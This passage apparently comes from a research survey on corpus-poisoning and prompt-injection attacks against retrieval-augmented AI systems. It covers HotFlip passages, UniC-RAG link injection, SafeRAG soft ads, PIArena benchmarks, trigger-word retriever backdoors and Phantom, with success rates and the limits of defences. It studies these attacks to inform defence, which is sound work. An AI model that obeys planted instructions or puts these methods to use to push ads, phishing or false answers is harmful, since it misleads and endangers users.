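An attacker altering text has to replace a whole word or word fragment at a time, whereas a pixel can be changed by a tiny amount. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) adapted a method called HotFlip to choose the replacements. It starts with a passage of 50 tokens and picks a token at random. It then uses the encoder's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the score, to estimate which replacements would bring the passage closest to a set of sample questions. The method tries the best candidates, makes a swap and repeats the process 5,000 times. The resulting passage is gibberish to a human reader. To plant several passages, Zhong and colleagues sorted the questions into groups and made one passage for each group.

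The researchers attacked two large collections, Natural Questions with 2.7 million passages and MS MARCO with 8.8 million. The attacker knew the retriever and had the training questions for each collection. The researchers tested the attack on other questions from the same source, and counted it as a success on a question if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results.

The results varied widely between retrievers. When only one passage was planted, Contriever, which was trained without labelled examples, returned it for 84.2% of the Natural Questions queries. Retrievers trained on questions paired with the passages that answer them almost never returned it. Even with 50 planted passages, three of these retrievers, DPR-nq, DPR-mul and ANCE, returned at least one for only 18.8% to 34.3% of queries. It took 500 planted passages, under 0.02% of the collection, for every retriever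 to return at least one for half or more of the queries.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* and mostly confirmed these results. The table gives the top-20 rates on Natural Questions, with the 2023 figure first and the rerun figure second.

| Retriever | Training | 1 planted passage | 50 planted passages |
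|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Without labels | 84.2% / 80.1% | 99.4% / 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms | Without labels, then with | 0.5% / 48.4% | 80.9% / 96.0% |
| DPR-nq | With labels | 0.0% / 0.0% | 18.8% / 7.0% |
| DPR-mul | With labels | 0.0% / 0.0% | 28.3% / 24.4% |
| ANCE | With labels | 1.0% / 1.0% | 34.3% / 34.5% |

Contriever-ms is the exception. Li and colleagues suspect a misprint in the 2023 paper but had not heard back from its authors by the time of publication. If the rerun is right, training on labelled data isn't enough to protect a retriever, because Contriever-ms had that training and still returned one planted passage for nearly half of the queries.

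Vector length may be part of the explanation. The worked example gave every vector a length of 1, but these retrievers score with a plain dot product, which grows with length. Li and colleagues found that the planted passages for Contriever had an average length of 8.51, against 1.69 for normal passages. In the example, a hub five times as long would score 3.0 with every query and outrank even a perfect match, which scores 1.0. For Dragon+, a more recent and more robust retriever, the planted passages were only slightly longer than normal ones (70.87 against 65.65). Cosine similarity ignores length, so using it would remove this advantage, but not the one that comes from direction.

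Li and colleagues also cut the time to produce one passage from four hours to 15 minutes by scoring it against the average vector of the sample questions instead of against each question. The same shortcut works for images. When the score is a dot product, the score against the average vector equals the average of the individual scores.

### Working without the questions

An outside attacker rarely has a list of the questions people ask, so Li and colleagues replaced the sample questions with documents from the collection, which an attacker could gather by using the search system. They tested this on ArguAna, which has 8,674 texts, and FiQA, a financial collection with 57,638. They planted passages equal to 0.01% of each collection, about one in ArguAna and six in FiQA. With both versions of Contriever, a planted passage appeared in the top 20 results for over 80% of queries. The same attack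 had little effect on either DPR model or on Dragon+.

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas, 2025), a second paper from the same research group, describes an attack that uses no questions. The researchers first train a model to turn an encoder's output back into text. Then, instead of swapping words one by one, they alter the encoded form of a real document so that the model produces different words but the document's vector barely changes. To poison a whole collection, they divide it into clusters and make one such altered copy of the most central document in each.

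Their main target was a retriever called SimLM, whose inner workings the attacker knew. On Touché-2020, a collection of 382,545 texts, planting 0.01%, or about 38 documents, was enough for what they describe as a high success rate. Across the three collections they tested, their method and HotFlip were about equally effective, but theirs was faster and produced more natural-looking text. In a separate test on Natural Questions, where each planted text copied the position of one top-ranked document, their method took about two minutes per text and HotFlip almost ten. The resulting texts also had a much lower perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model (231 against 8,022), which makes them harder for an automatic filter to catch. They still made no sense to a reader. The attack is meant to fill search results with useless text and doesn't force a message or a false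 answer.

Not knowing the retriever is a bigger obstacle for attackers. Zhong and colleagues found that passages made for one retriever succeeded on less than 0.5% of queries with a similar retriever, and on none with a retriever from a different family. In the rerun, most such transfers had a success rate of 0.0%. Passages made for Contriever also failed completely against BM25, a traditional keyword-matching method.

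### Making the planted text carry a message

Most of these text experiments measure how many queries retrieve a planted document, but don't show what a user would read. A passage ranked twentieth counts as a success, although many RAG systems pass only five documents to the generator, and later stages may discard the passage. A gibberish passage also contains no brand or message to promote.

Zhong and colleagues ran one small test of forced content. They fixed the opening of each passage to a slogan about the government poisoning people with chemtrails and optimised only the rest. On Contriever, one passage was then retrieved for 11.7% of queries, compared with 84.2% without the slogan. With ten passages, the figure fell from 98.1% to 59.6%. The slogan took up words that could otherwise have been optimised for retrieval. Zhong and colleagues infer that users would see the slogan after two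 or three queries, but this holds only if they use a search engine and look through all 20 results. In a RAG system, the generator may leave the slogan out of its answer.

In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) targeted the answer itself as well as retrieval. Their attack is an enforced-information attack in the full sense, since it tries to put the same web link into answers to questions on any subject. As in PoisonedRAG, each planted text has a part that gets it retrieved and a payload, which here is a fixed instruction to give the user a message with the link. The attackers knew the retriever but nothing about the contents of the knowledge base. They planted 100 texts to cover 500 questions, and Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, generated the answers.

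| Knowledge base | Number of texts | Questions that retrieved a planted text (top 5) | Answers with the link | Inclusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.7 million | 94.2% | 82.2% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 5.6 million | 99.6% | 90.8% | 91% |
| MS MARCO | 10.0 million | 84.4% | 73.2% | 87% |
| Wikipedia | 47.8 million | 87.6% | 68.2% | 78% |

The inclusion rate is the share of answers containing the link divided by the share of questions that retrieved a planted text. This assumes that the model never produced the invented link by itself. When Geng and colleagues planted the payload without the retrieval part, no question retrieved it.

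These rates are high, but they don't show that one text can come up for everything. The attackers built 100 texts for 500 questions they had chosen in advance, so each text had to cover about five, and the rates were measured on those same questions. After a language model reworded the questions, retrieval fell from 84.4% to 68.8% on MS MARCO and by less than five points on Natural Questions and Wikipedia. This suggests that an attacker who can guess what people will ask doesn't need to predict how they will phrase it, but it is little evidence about questions on subjects the attacker never considered.

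UniC-RAG puts similar questions together in groups of equal size. If its attack texts were true hubs, random groups should work about as well. They did on HotpotQA, where retrieval was 98.6% with random groups and 99.6% with similar ones. On Natural Questions, retrieval was 72.2% with random groups and 94.2% with similar ones, and the gap was about as large on MS MARCO and Wikipedia. So on those three collections, the attack seems to depend at least partly on many local hubs, each close to a few related questions.

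The main results also come from Contriever with dot-product scoring, the combination most vulnerable to this kind of attack. With two versions of DPR, retrieval on HotpotQA fell to 61–64%. That is still well above what Zhong and colleagues achieved with 50 passages, but Geng and colleagues planted twice as many texts and aimed them at known questions.

### Attacks that stay on one subject

*MIRAGE*, the attack on all questions about a fact or a document, has the most realistic assumptions. Chen and colleagues plant a single document and assume no access to the retriever, the generator, the knowledge base or users' questions. They work instead with a stand-in retriever, a stand-in language model and invented questions. They score each draft of the document on its similarity to the invented questions and on how often the stand-in model gives the false answer when shown both the draft and the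 true source. A language model then compares the best draft with the worst, explains the difference and writes improved versions. *MIRAGE* outperformed earlier attacks across three retrievers and three generators, in tests that used long specialist documents from fields such as biomedicine and finance and real questions held back from the drafting process.

The attack aims to produce a wrong answer to many related questions, so even a perfect result would not show whether it works for unrelated ones. But the design suggests a limit for readable text. Chen and colleagues include only a few of the invented questions in each document, because too many different questions would make its vector less distinct and could make it harder to retrieve for any of them. If so, a promoter who wants a plausible web page to come up for every subject has a problem that an attacker who plants gibberish can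 avoid.

A document built to force a single answer may almost never be retrieved for other questions. In an October 2026 paper on Logic Hijacking, a single-answer attack, the researchers tried 100 unrelated queries and the retriever never returned their document. With only 100 queries, the true retrieval rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below the rates for a hub.

Texts written for one question can still come up for others. For comparison with UniC-RAG, Geng and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG to carry the same link and made texts for 100 of their 500 questions. If each text came up only for its own question, at most 20% of the questions would retrieve one. On Natural Questions, MS MARCO and Wikipedia, between 16% and 17% did. On HotpotQA, 69.2% did, so texts written for one question came up for many others. The HotpotQA questions may resemble each other more, or the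 retriever, Contriever, may rank such texts highly whatever the question. Results from such a test therefore apply only to the retriever, documents and questions used in it.

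## Experiments on generation: does the model repeat planted promotion?

A poisoned document that the retriever returns can get its promotion into the answer in two ways. It can contain an instruction to include the promotion, or it can present the promotion as information, as a soft ad does, so that the model repeats it when summarising its sources.

Defences against prompt injection may not stop soft ads, because most of them either search the retrieved text for instructions or train the model to ignore them, and a soft ad contains no instructions. A model that ignored every instruction in its retrieved documents would still use those documents as a source of facts.

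The defence in *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) uses small trained add-ons to change how the model represents retrieved text internally, so that it reads the text without carrying out instructions in it. The wording stays the same, and the model could still quote all 500 test passages exactly. A developer needs this because the answer has to come from those passages. But the model can also read a soft ad in a passage, and nothing in the defence is designed to make the model leave the ad out.

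### Soft ads in news articles

In *SafeRAG*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested soft ads as one of four attacks in a Chinese-language benchmark. In August and September 2024, they collected news reports on politics, finance, technology, culture and the military. The language model DeepSeek wrote a question about each report and picked out eight sentences that answered it. The researchers checked 110 of these sets by hand and kept 100.

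Annotators with a background in journalism then chose the sentence that could most easily carry an ad and wrote one to suit it. They used two methods:

- **Direct insertion** adds the ad and leaves the rest of the sentence almost unchanged. In one example, a forecast of American interest-rate cuts gained an opening phrase that credited the figures to a named financial platform.
- **Indirect insertion** rewrites the sentence so that the product borrows someone's authority. One original sentence had a health official reporting that the government had set up 13 national and 125 regional medical centres. In the altered version, the official reported the government's strong support for an online health education platform.

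The indirect example is also disinformation, since it replaces the original fact with an invented endorsement.

The researchers inserted the ads at three points: in the knowledge base, among the retrieved texts, and among the texts left after a filter. At the last two points, the ad replaced the lowest-ranked genuine text, so it did not have to be retrieved. The attack worked best when ads were inserted after the filter and worst when they were inserted in the knowledge base, as expected if each stage can remove the ad.

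To measure success, Liang and colleagues counted the share of the ad's keywords that appeared in the answer. This measure agreed with human judgement in every case they checked. They scored retrieval separately:

$$RA = \frac{\text{Recall}(gc) + (1 - \text{Recall}(ac))}{2}$$

Recall(gc) is the share of genuine texts that the retriever returned, and Recall(ac) is the share of attack texts that it returned. A retriever that returned everything would score 0.5, and one that returned all the genuine texts and no attack texts would score 1.

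Soft ads worked about equally well whether the system used vector search, keyword search, a hybrid of the two, or a hybrid with a reranker. This isn't surprising, because each ad was part of a sentence that already answered the question.

Filtering mattered more, but its effect depended on the method. One filter, called NLI, had a language model discard any text that didn't help to answer the question. It had almost no effect, because a sentence that contains an ad can still be useful. A compressor called SKR had a model summarise the retrieved texts and keep only what the question required. This removed soft ads effectively, but in tests of other attacks it also removed details that the answer needed.

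The attack's success rate was 73% with ChatGLM 6B, 71% with GPT-4, 63% with GPT-4o, 62% with DeepSeek and Qwen 14B, 53% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen 7B, and 41% with Baichuan 13B. ChatGLM 6B is the smallest of the open models, so Liang and colleagues' suggestion that lighter models are safer than stronger ones doesn't hold for soft ads. Developers have since replaced all eight models several times over, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would repeat such an ad.

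The set-up also favoured the ad, because the generator received only two texts and one of them was the ad.

### Instructions to promote a product

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, April 2026), from the same research group as UniC-RAG, tested instructions on a larger scale. It covers 1,700 tasks from 13 data sets, including question answering, summarising and code completion. The researchers inserted an instruction into the text that came with each task. The instructions were split equally among four goals: sending the user to a phishing site, promoting a product or company, falsely claiming that the user had run out of credit or let a subscription lapse, and imitating a system error.

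GPT-5 wrote each instruction from the user's request, the text and the goal. It was also given instructions it had already written, so that it wouldn't repeat itself, and it could not change the original text. Each instruction had to match the text's subject and style, preferably in under 30 tokens, and ask for something that is easy to check for in an answer. A promotion had to recommend a specific product or company without a web link.

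A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, judged whether each response carried out the injected instruction. On the shorter tasks, it also judged whether the response completed the user's request, but not whether the response was correct. The researchers checked 100 samples by hand and found 98% of the judgements accurate.

The table shows ten models on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages.

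| Model | Followed the injected instruction | Completed the user's task | Did both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 97% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 51% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 81% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 67% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 65% | 48% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 59% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 56% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 66% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 64% | 52% |
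| GPT-4o | 92% | 57% | 49% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. GPT-5 followed the injected instruction in 70% of cases and completed the user's task in 81%. These add up to 151%, so it must have done both in at least 51% of cases. This is the outcome a promoter wants. In most of the successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model also completed the user's task.

These figures pool the four goals, and half of the injected instructions imitated an error or denied access. Geng and colleagues give no separate rate for promotion. Penman gives one for the 200 tasks from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which imitate a RAG system. He ran them on Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model, without any defence. Promotion succeeded in 54% of cases, compared with 82% for false system errors, 56% for phishing and 20% for false denials of access.

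With 50 tasks per goal, promotion and phishing differ by only one response, and the true rate for promotion could be anywhere from about 40% to 67%. Promotion was clearly harder to plant than a false error and easier than a denial of access, at least in this model. Qwen3.5-9B still answered 68% of the attacked questions correctly, and 74% with Penman's defence, which cut the attacks' overall success rate from 53% to 0.5%.

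The same model followed 97.5% of the injected instructions on SQuAD v2, nearly twice its rate on the RAG tasks, where the text is several times longer. The 54% rate for promotion therefore reflects those tasks as much as the model.

### How the defences fared

Geng and colleagues tested eight defences, with Qwen3-4B as the generator. Three clean the text before the generator reads it, one uses a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and four block any text that looks like an attack. The table gives the results for 100 questions from Natural Questions. The first column of figures shows how often the system completed the user's task without an attack, and the other three show how often attacks succeeded.

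| Defence | Method | Task completed, no attack | Plain instruction | Rewritten instruction | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91% | 49% | 100% | 81% |
| PISanitizer | Cleans text | 91% | 10% | 92% | 67% |
| DataFilter | Cleans text | 83% | 30% | 82% | 78% |
| PromptArmor | Cleans text | 91% | 49% | 98% | 82% |
| SecAlign++ | Trained model | 78% | 5% | 8% | 58% |
| DataSentinel | Blocks text | 80% | 29% | 37% | 44% |
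| PromptGuard | Blocks text | 83% | 25% | 99% | 74% |
| PIGuard | Blocks text | 91% | 21% | 87% | 81% |
| AttentionTracker | Blocks text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

AttentionTracker stopped the attacks by blocking everything, including text that nobody had tampered with.

To produce the rewritten instructions, an attacking language model disguised the original instruction in ten ways, such as an editor's correction or a note from the author. It tried the versions on the defended system and revised those that failed. The attack counted as a success if any version worked, so the 100% in the table is not the chance that one planted text would work. The attacker also had to know the user's question and see the system's responses, which someone who plants a document for thousands of unknown questions cannot do.

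The last column, which is the most relevant to soft ads, shows results for the PoisonedRAG method, which plants false information that need not contain any instruction. SecAlign++ reduced the success rate of plain instructions from 49% to 5%, but that of false statements only from 81% to 58%. PIGuard more than halved the rate for plain instructions and left the rate for false statements unchanged. Geng and colleagues describe all the defences as ineffective against false statements. This slightly understates the effect of DataSentinel, which reduced the rate to 44%, but no usable defence came close to stopping the attack.

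This result concerns false answers, so applying it to soft ads is an inference. Both may lack an instruction that a defense could detect. Soft ads could be harder to stop, since the other documents rarely contradict them. They could also be easier to stop, because a soft ad may have little to do with the user's question, while a false answer addresses it directly.

### Tests that assume retrieval

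Geng and colleagues insert each instruction into a text that the user's task already depends on. In a real RAG system, an attacker would have to be able to edit a page that the retriever was about to return. Liang and colleagues do run a retriever when they put the ad in the knowledge base, but their data set has only three texts for each question, the ad and two genuine sentences. The retriever returns two. Even if all 100 questions share one knowledge base, it holds about 300 sentences, compared with millions in the experiments on retrieval.

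These tests therefore measure the inclusion rate and provide almost no information about coverage. This is a reasonable way to compare generators because every model reads the same text. But if a promoter's document had 1% coverage, then at Qwen3.5-9B's 54% inclusion rate the promotion would appear in about one answer in 185.

The scoring can also overstate how often answers include the planted promotion. Counting keywords doesn't distinguish an answer that recommends a product from one that warns about an ad for it. Penman found a case in his own results where the model quoted the injected sentence while reasoning but left the phishing link out of its answer. The scoring rule still counted this as a success because the link appeared in the quotation.

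### Does the promotion have to fit the question?

None of these experiments tests promotion unrelated to the question, so they don't measure how relevance affects whether a model repeats it. Liang and colleagues fitted every ad to its sentence, Geng and colleagues matched every instruction to its text, and Penman reused the instructions from Geng and colleagues.

Indirect evidence suggests that models don't reliably ignore an instruction just because it is off-topic. The SEP benchmark hides a harmless question inside the text for an unrelated task. In Penman's tests, Qwen3.5-9B without a defence answered the hidden question in 71.7% of cases. UniC-RAG, which used one link for questions on any subject, also had high inclusion rates. Neither test had a version in which the instruction suited the task, so the rates might have been higher with a better fit.

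Some of the results on long texts suggest that the user's task matters too. With no defence, Qwen3-4B followed a plain injected instruction in 85% of cases when summarising government reports and in 80% when summarising news. When it answered a specific question from a text about as long as the reports, it followed the instruction in only 10% to 14% of cases. This may be because a summary draws on the whole text, while a narrow question lets the model skip most of it, including the instruction. The data sets differ in other ways, though, and Geng and colleagues didn't set out to test this.

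Soft ads probably depend more on relevance than instructions do, because the model includes a soft ad only if it treats the ad as part of the answer. An instruction gives the model a reason to add something the user didn't ask for. The compressor in Liang and colleagues' experiment kept only what the question required, so it removed ads even though they fit the surrounding text. An ad for a meal service would be even less likely to appear in an answer about parking.

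If this is right, a promoter who wants a brand in every answer has to choose between two imperfect methods. An instruction can work on unrelated questions, but the defences are built to catch instructions. Soft ads avoid most of those defences, but the promoter would need a different ad for each topic. An experimenter could test this by writing the same promotion as an instruction and as a soft ad, placing each version in the same position for related and unrelated questions, and comparing how often the promotion appears in the answers in each of the four cases.

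## Experiments on complete systems

Measuring how many users would see a promotion requires running the retriever and the generator together and counting the answers that contain it. The count will be low if either coverage or inclusion rate is low. Clop and Teglia published an early experiment of this kind in October 2024, with advertising as an explicit goal. They also tested the retriever and the generator separately, so readers can work out which one limited the attack.

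### A coupon code in answers about nutrition

The generator test used three small open models and an injected instruction with one of three goals: promoting a meal-delivery service with a coupon code, adding a link, or replacing the answer with a notice about technical problems. An attack succeeded if the code, the link or the notice appeared in the answer. For each question, the retriever supplied nine ordinary documents, and Clop and Teglia tried the instruction at each of the ten possible positions among them.

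They also wrote each instruction at six levels of insistence. The first was a plain request, and the later levels added, in order, a reason, emphasis, a warning about the consequences of not complying, more emphasis, and a complaint that the model had failed to comply before. They tested each combination of position and level on 100 questions from each of three data sets.

Averaged over the three goals, including the coupon code, Llama-3-8B carried out the instruction in up to 91% of cases and Vicuna-7B in at most 27%. The instruction succeeded less often the further down the list of documents it appeared. In first position, levels three to five worked best, while further down, milder wording worked slightly better. A promoter therefore seems to gain more from a high rank than from more insistent wording.

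For the retriever test, Clop and Teglia paired each goal with a topic, so that questions about nutrition would bring up the coupon code and questions about Alzheimer's disease would bring up the link. They used ChatGPT to write passages on each topic that were meant to be retrieved, and combined these with a level-three instruction. They planted a small set of these documents in two collections, a medical one with 3,633 documents and the general HotpotQA collection with over five million. The table shows how often at least one planted document was among the $k$ that the retriever returned.

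| Topic | Collection | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Medical | 63% | 86% | 95% | 99% |
| Alzheimer's disease | HotpotQA | 17% | 61% | 78% | 91% |
| Nutrition | Medical | 14% | 25% | 37% | 46% |
| Nutrition | HotpotQA | 6% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

The narrow topic was easier to attack because nearly every question about it contains the word "Alzheimer", so the questions' vectors lie close together and one document can be near all of them. Nutrition questions share no such word, and a general passage on healthy eating may not be close to a question about salt or one about vitamin D. An attacker could write a separate document for each part of the topic, but would then have to plant more documents.

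When Clop and Teglia ran the two parts together, the coupon code appeared in 15% to 44% of answers to nutrition questions, depending on the model, the collection and $k$. On the medical collection alone, the range was 18% to 37%.

With Llama-3-8B, almost all of the attack's failures occurred because the system didn't retrieve a planted document. In all five settings where the paper gives both figures, the share of answers containing the code equalled the share of questions for which the system retrieved a planted document, so the model must have included the code almost every time it received one. For Vicuna-7B, dividing the first share by the second gives an inclusion rate of 59% to 100%.

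These rates for Vicuna-7B are far higher than its results in the generator test. Clop and Teglia suggest that the instruction worked better because a meal service suits a question about nutrition. This would help to answer whether a promotion has to fit the user's question, which SafeRAG and PIArena left open. However, a good fit was evidently not enough on its own to get the link into answers. The injected text described the link as being about Alzheimer's disease, and at $k = 10$ on the medical collection the retriever returned a planted document for 95% of the questions, but Vicuna-7B added the link to only 19% of answers.

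All of these rates apply to questions on the chosen topic. If a fifth of the questions put to a hospital chatbot were about nutrition, and the system retrieved the planted documents only for those questions, a success rate of 37% would put the coupon code in about 7% of all answers.

### Tampering with the retriever

Clop and Teglia almost eliminated the retrieval problem by poisoning the data on which a victim fine-tunes the retriever. This training minimises the loss

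$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q, d^+))}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q, d^+)) + \sum_{d^-} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(q, d^-))}$$

Here $q$ is a training question, $d^+$ is the document paired with it, each $d^-$ is another document, and sim is the cosine similarity. The loss falls as the question's vector moves closer to the vector of its paired document and further from the vectors of the others. The attacker adds pairs in which $q$ is a question about nutrition and $d^+$ is the poisoned document.

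The researchers trained the query encoder but not the document encoder, so the vectors of nutrition questions moved towards the poisoned document's vector, which stayed fixed. The document therefore needed no extra text to get retrieved and could consist entirely of the payload.

After this training, the retriever put the poisoned document first for 97% of nutrition questions on the medical collection and 98% on HotpotQA. For questions about Alzheimer's disease, the figures were 100% and 99%. On the medical collection, Llama-3-8B then included the coupon code in 96% of its answers to nutrition questions, and Vicuna-7B in 71% to 84%. The share of ordinary questions with a relevant first result rose from 48% to 52%, the same as after fine-tuning on clean data.

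The same trick would be easier to detect if an attacker extended it to every question. If a poisoned document always ranked first, no ordinary question would have a relevant first result, and a developer who monitored how often the first result was relevant would notice at once.

Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, studied malicious retrievers in agentic search, where a language model writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who devised the SLOT taxonomy.) The attacker publishes a trained retriever and does not tamper with the documents. The retriever behaves normally unless the user's question contains a trigger. The system sends the original question to the retriever with each new query, so the trigger is present in every round.

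Retrievers that compare meanings don't normally react to single words, but training can make them do so. Xu and colleagues trained separate retrievers to react to "author", to "how" and to a pair of hash signs. In one attack, the trigger made the retriever return passages of little relevance. They tested this on 90 unmodified questions that already contained "author". The F1 score, which measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one, was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retriever.

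Users can therefore set off such a backdoor by accident, as an attacker wants. How often this happens depends on the trigger word. In the samples that Xu and colleagues used for another test, the trigger occurred naturally in 8 of 1,000 questions from one data set and 30 of 1,000 from another. A more common word, such as "how", would presumably appear in many more.

Another of their attacks is closer to enforced information. They trained the retriever to return one existing document, about Pavia Cathedral, whenever the question contained "author". They tested this by adding the word to 1,000 questions from each of two data sets. For 99.8% to 100% of the questions, the document was among the top three results in every round of searching. A promoter could do the same with a page about its own company that the victim had already indexed, without planting a document.

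However, Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether anything from the chosen document appeared in the answers. Adding the trigger to a question also made the answers much worse, lowering F1 scores by 22.5 to 30.1 points. The attack would therefore be more useful for sabotage than for promotion, because a promoter wants the rest of the answer to be good.

### A brand name as the trigger

An attacker can also make a planted document respond to a word without tampering with the retriever. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, built single passages that the retriever returns only when a question contains a chosen name, such as that of a company or a celebrity. They started with $n$ questions that don't contain the trigger $t$ and made a second version of each with the trigger added at the end. They then optimised the opening of the passage $p$ to minimise

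$$L_{\mathrm{ret}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left[ \mathrm{sim}(p, q_j) - \mathrm{sim}(p, q_j \oplus t) \right]$$

where $q_j \oplus t$ is question $q_j$ with the trigger added. The first term moves the passage away from ordinary questions, and the second moves it towards the same questions with the trigger. Optimisation was necessary because a passage that just repeated the trigger many times never reached the top results.

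The rest of the passage contains a command. Some models only sometimes followed a command to express a hostile opinion, so Chaudhari and colleagues added another optimised string for those models. This raised the success rate by about 38 percentage points on Vicuna-7B and Gemma-7B.

One test of the attack used MS MARCO, which has more than eight million passages. The system retrieved five passages per question, and each trigger was tested with 25 questions. The attacker knew both the retriever, Contriever, and the generator. The retriever failed to return the poisoned passage for 0% to 10.7% of questions containing the trigger, depending on which trigger was used.

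The study's five attack goals did not include promotion. The closest was making the system give a hostile opinion of the brand or person in the question. Under attack, 80% to 96% of the answers from four models contained such an opinion, and none did without the attack. The success rates for another goal, making the system refuse to answer, are harder to interpret because models can also refuse without an attack. Gemma-7B refused 67% of questions about Spotify under attack and 57% without it.

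Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked Chat with RTX, an application from the chip maker NVIDIA that answers questions from files on the user's computer. They didn't know which retriever it used, so they built the document with Contriever and added it to the application's default collection of gaming content. With "Xbox" as the trigger, the document ranked first and the model produced the hostile opinion. In a second test, the knowledge base held emails from the energy company Enron, and with "credit" as the trigger, the application printed the emails it had retrieved.

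The successful tests on Chat with RTX are evidence that the attack can work on a released product, but the researchers present them as a demonstration and give no success rate. Zhong and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, found that text optimised for one retriever almost never worked on another. The Chat with RTX tests don't show how often an attacker would overcome this problem.

A trigger also limits the attack to questions that contain it. The passage can affect the answer to any question that names Xbox, whether about prices or repairs. A promoter might use a rival's name as the trigger, so that its own product appeared whenever someone asked about the rival. To appear in answers about salt or parking, the promoter would need other triggers and probably other documents.

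### Altering the question as well

*PIDP-Attack* works on questions about any subject, but only because the attacker both plants passages and adds a suffix to every query, for instance through a compromised plug-in. The suffix steers retrieval towards the five planted passages, which support a false answer to a question the attacker chose, and instructs the generator to answer that question instead of the user's.

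The experiments used eight models and three data sets, and Contriever returned five passages. On average, the false answer appeared in 98.1% of responses. The lowest rate for any combination of model and data set was 89%, for gpt-oss-120b on MS MARCO.

For comparison, the study also tested planted passages designed to work for any question without the suffix. These never produced the false answer on Natural Questions or MS MARCO, and did so in 4% to 8% of responses on HotpotQA, mainly because they were rarely retrieved. On Natural Questions, they made up an average of 2.4% of the five passages retrieved per question, so at most 12% of questions could have had one among their results.

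The comparison in *PIDP-Attack* may be unfair to planted documents, which it makes look almost useless unless the attacker can also change the query. With the same retriever and data set, Zhong and colleagues got a single passage into the top 20 results for 84% of questions. The top-five cut-off in *PIDP-Attack* is stricter, but the difference is so large that the paper may have tested a weak version of their method. UniC-RAG, which also used Contriever, got its link into most answers without changing any queries, although its attackers had chosen the questions in advance.

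Someone promoting a brand would not want to replace the answer to the user's question. They could presumably change the suffix to request a correct answer followed by an advertisement, but *PIDP-Attack* doesn't test this.

An attacker who can add text to every query may not need to plant documents, since the added text could itself contain the promotion. *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* describes two forms of what it calls Advertisement Embedding Attacks. In the first, an intermediary that passes requests to a language model adds promotional instructions to each one. In the second, the attacker builds the advertising into an open model and publishes it. Both have the same goal as an enforced-information attack, but they tamper with the service or the model instead of the documents, so an operator who searched the knowledge base for the source of the promotion would not find it there.

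### Where full pipelines stop attacks

The systems described so far pass the retriever's results straight to the generator, but two studies attacked systems with additional stages. De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024), in *Rag 'n Roll*, built question-answering systems with LangChain, a popular toolkit for RAG applications. They attacked 119 questions, each with its own false answer, in a knowledge base that also held 3,000 unrelated documents. Yin and colleagues tested only product promotion. They altered the listing that the reranker had ranked last of ten, too low to reach the generator. An attack succeeded if the generator then included the product in its three recommendations.

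**Chunking.** Most RAG systems split long documents into chunks and retrieve them separately. The default in *Rag 'n Roll* was 1,000 characters per chunk with an overlap of 200. If the text meant to get the document retrieved is at the top of a long document and the payload is further down, they can end up in different chunks, and the retriever may return the first without the payload.

De Stefano and colleagues found that the system gave the false answer alone in 18% of cases when the attracting text was at the top of the document, and in 27% when it came immediately before the false answer. An attacker who knows about chunking can avoid most of this loss by keeping the two parts together. For the same reason, Chaudhari and colleagues made their whole passage short enough to fit in one chunk.

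Yin and colleagues compared their full pipeline with the method of earlier studies, which had assumed that the altered document would still be retrieved. This assumption matters most when the attacker adds a fixed instruction that doesn't depend on the user's query. Only half of the listings with such an instruction stayed in the top ten with keyword search, and about two thirds did with vector search. The product's success rate fell from 41% to 12% with keyword search and from 46% to 17.5% with vector search.

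Retrieval helped some altered listings. In one attack, a language model wrote text that repeated the user's query several times, which made the listing a better match. With vector search, the attack's success rate rose from 54.5% to 59%. This does little to help a promoter with unrelated questions, because the text has to contain the query the user will ask.

In the product tests, more attacks failed at the reranker than at any other stage. With keyword search, an average of 77 in every 100 altered listings across seven attacks passed retrieval, 27 passed the reranker and reached the generator, and 21 were recommended. With vector search, the numbers were 83, 31 and 24.

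Success rates within these averages varied widely. Three attacks that used a language model to write and revise the added text succeeded in 39.5% to 59% of cases. Another three optimised a string of tokens, as Kumar and Lakkaraju did for their coffee machine, and none succeeded in more than 2.5%. Skipping the retrieval step didn't help these three, because the reranker still placed nearly all the listings containing their strings outside its top five.

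A reranker can also help an attacker. Yin and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-8B, as their reranker, so injected text could influence it too. In a separate test without fresh retrieval, adding the reranker and passing all ten listings to the generator raised the average success rate by 16.5 percentage points. Passing on only the top five then reduced it by 4.6 points. The reranker was more likely to promote an attacked listing near the end of its input, while the generator, like the models in Clop and Teglia's experiment, responded more to text near the beginning.

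In *Rag 'n Roll*, two of the three rerankers hardly affected the attacks. The third made them less successful, but it also halved the system's rate of correct answers when there was no attack. The two studies probably differ because of how many relevant documents the attacks competed with. A product listing had to displace one of five relevant rivals, while the knowledge base in *Rag 'n Roll* had only one genuine document for each question, so a reranker had few others on the subject to replace the false one.

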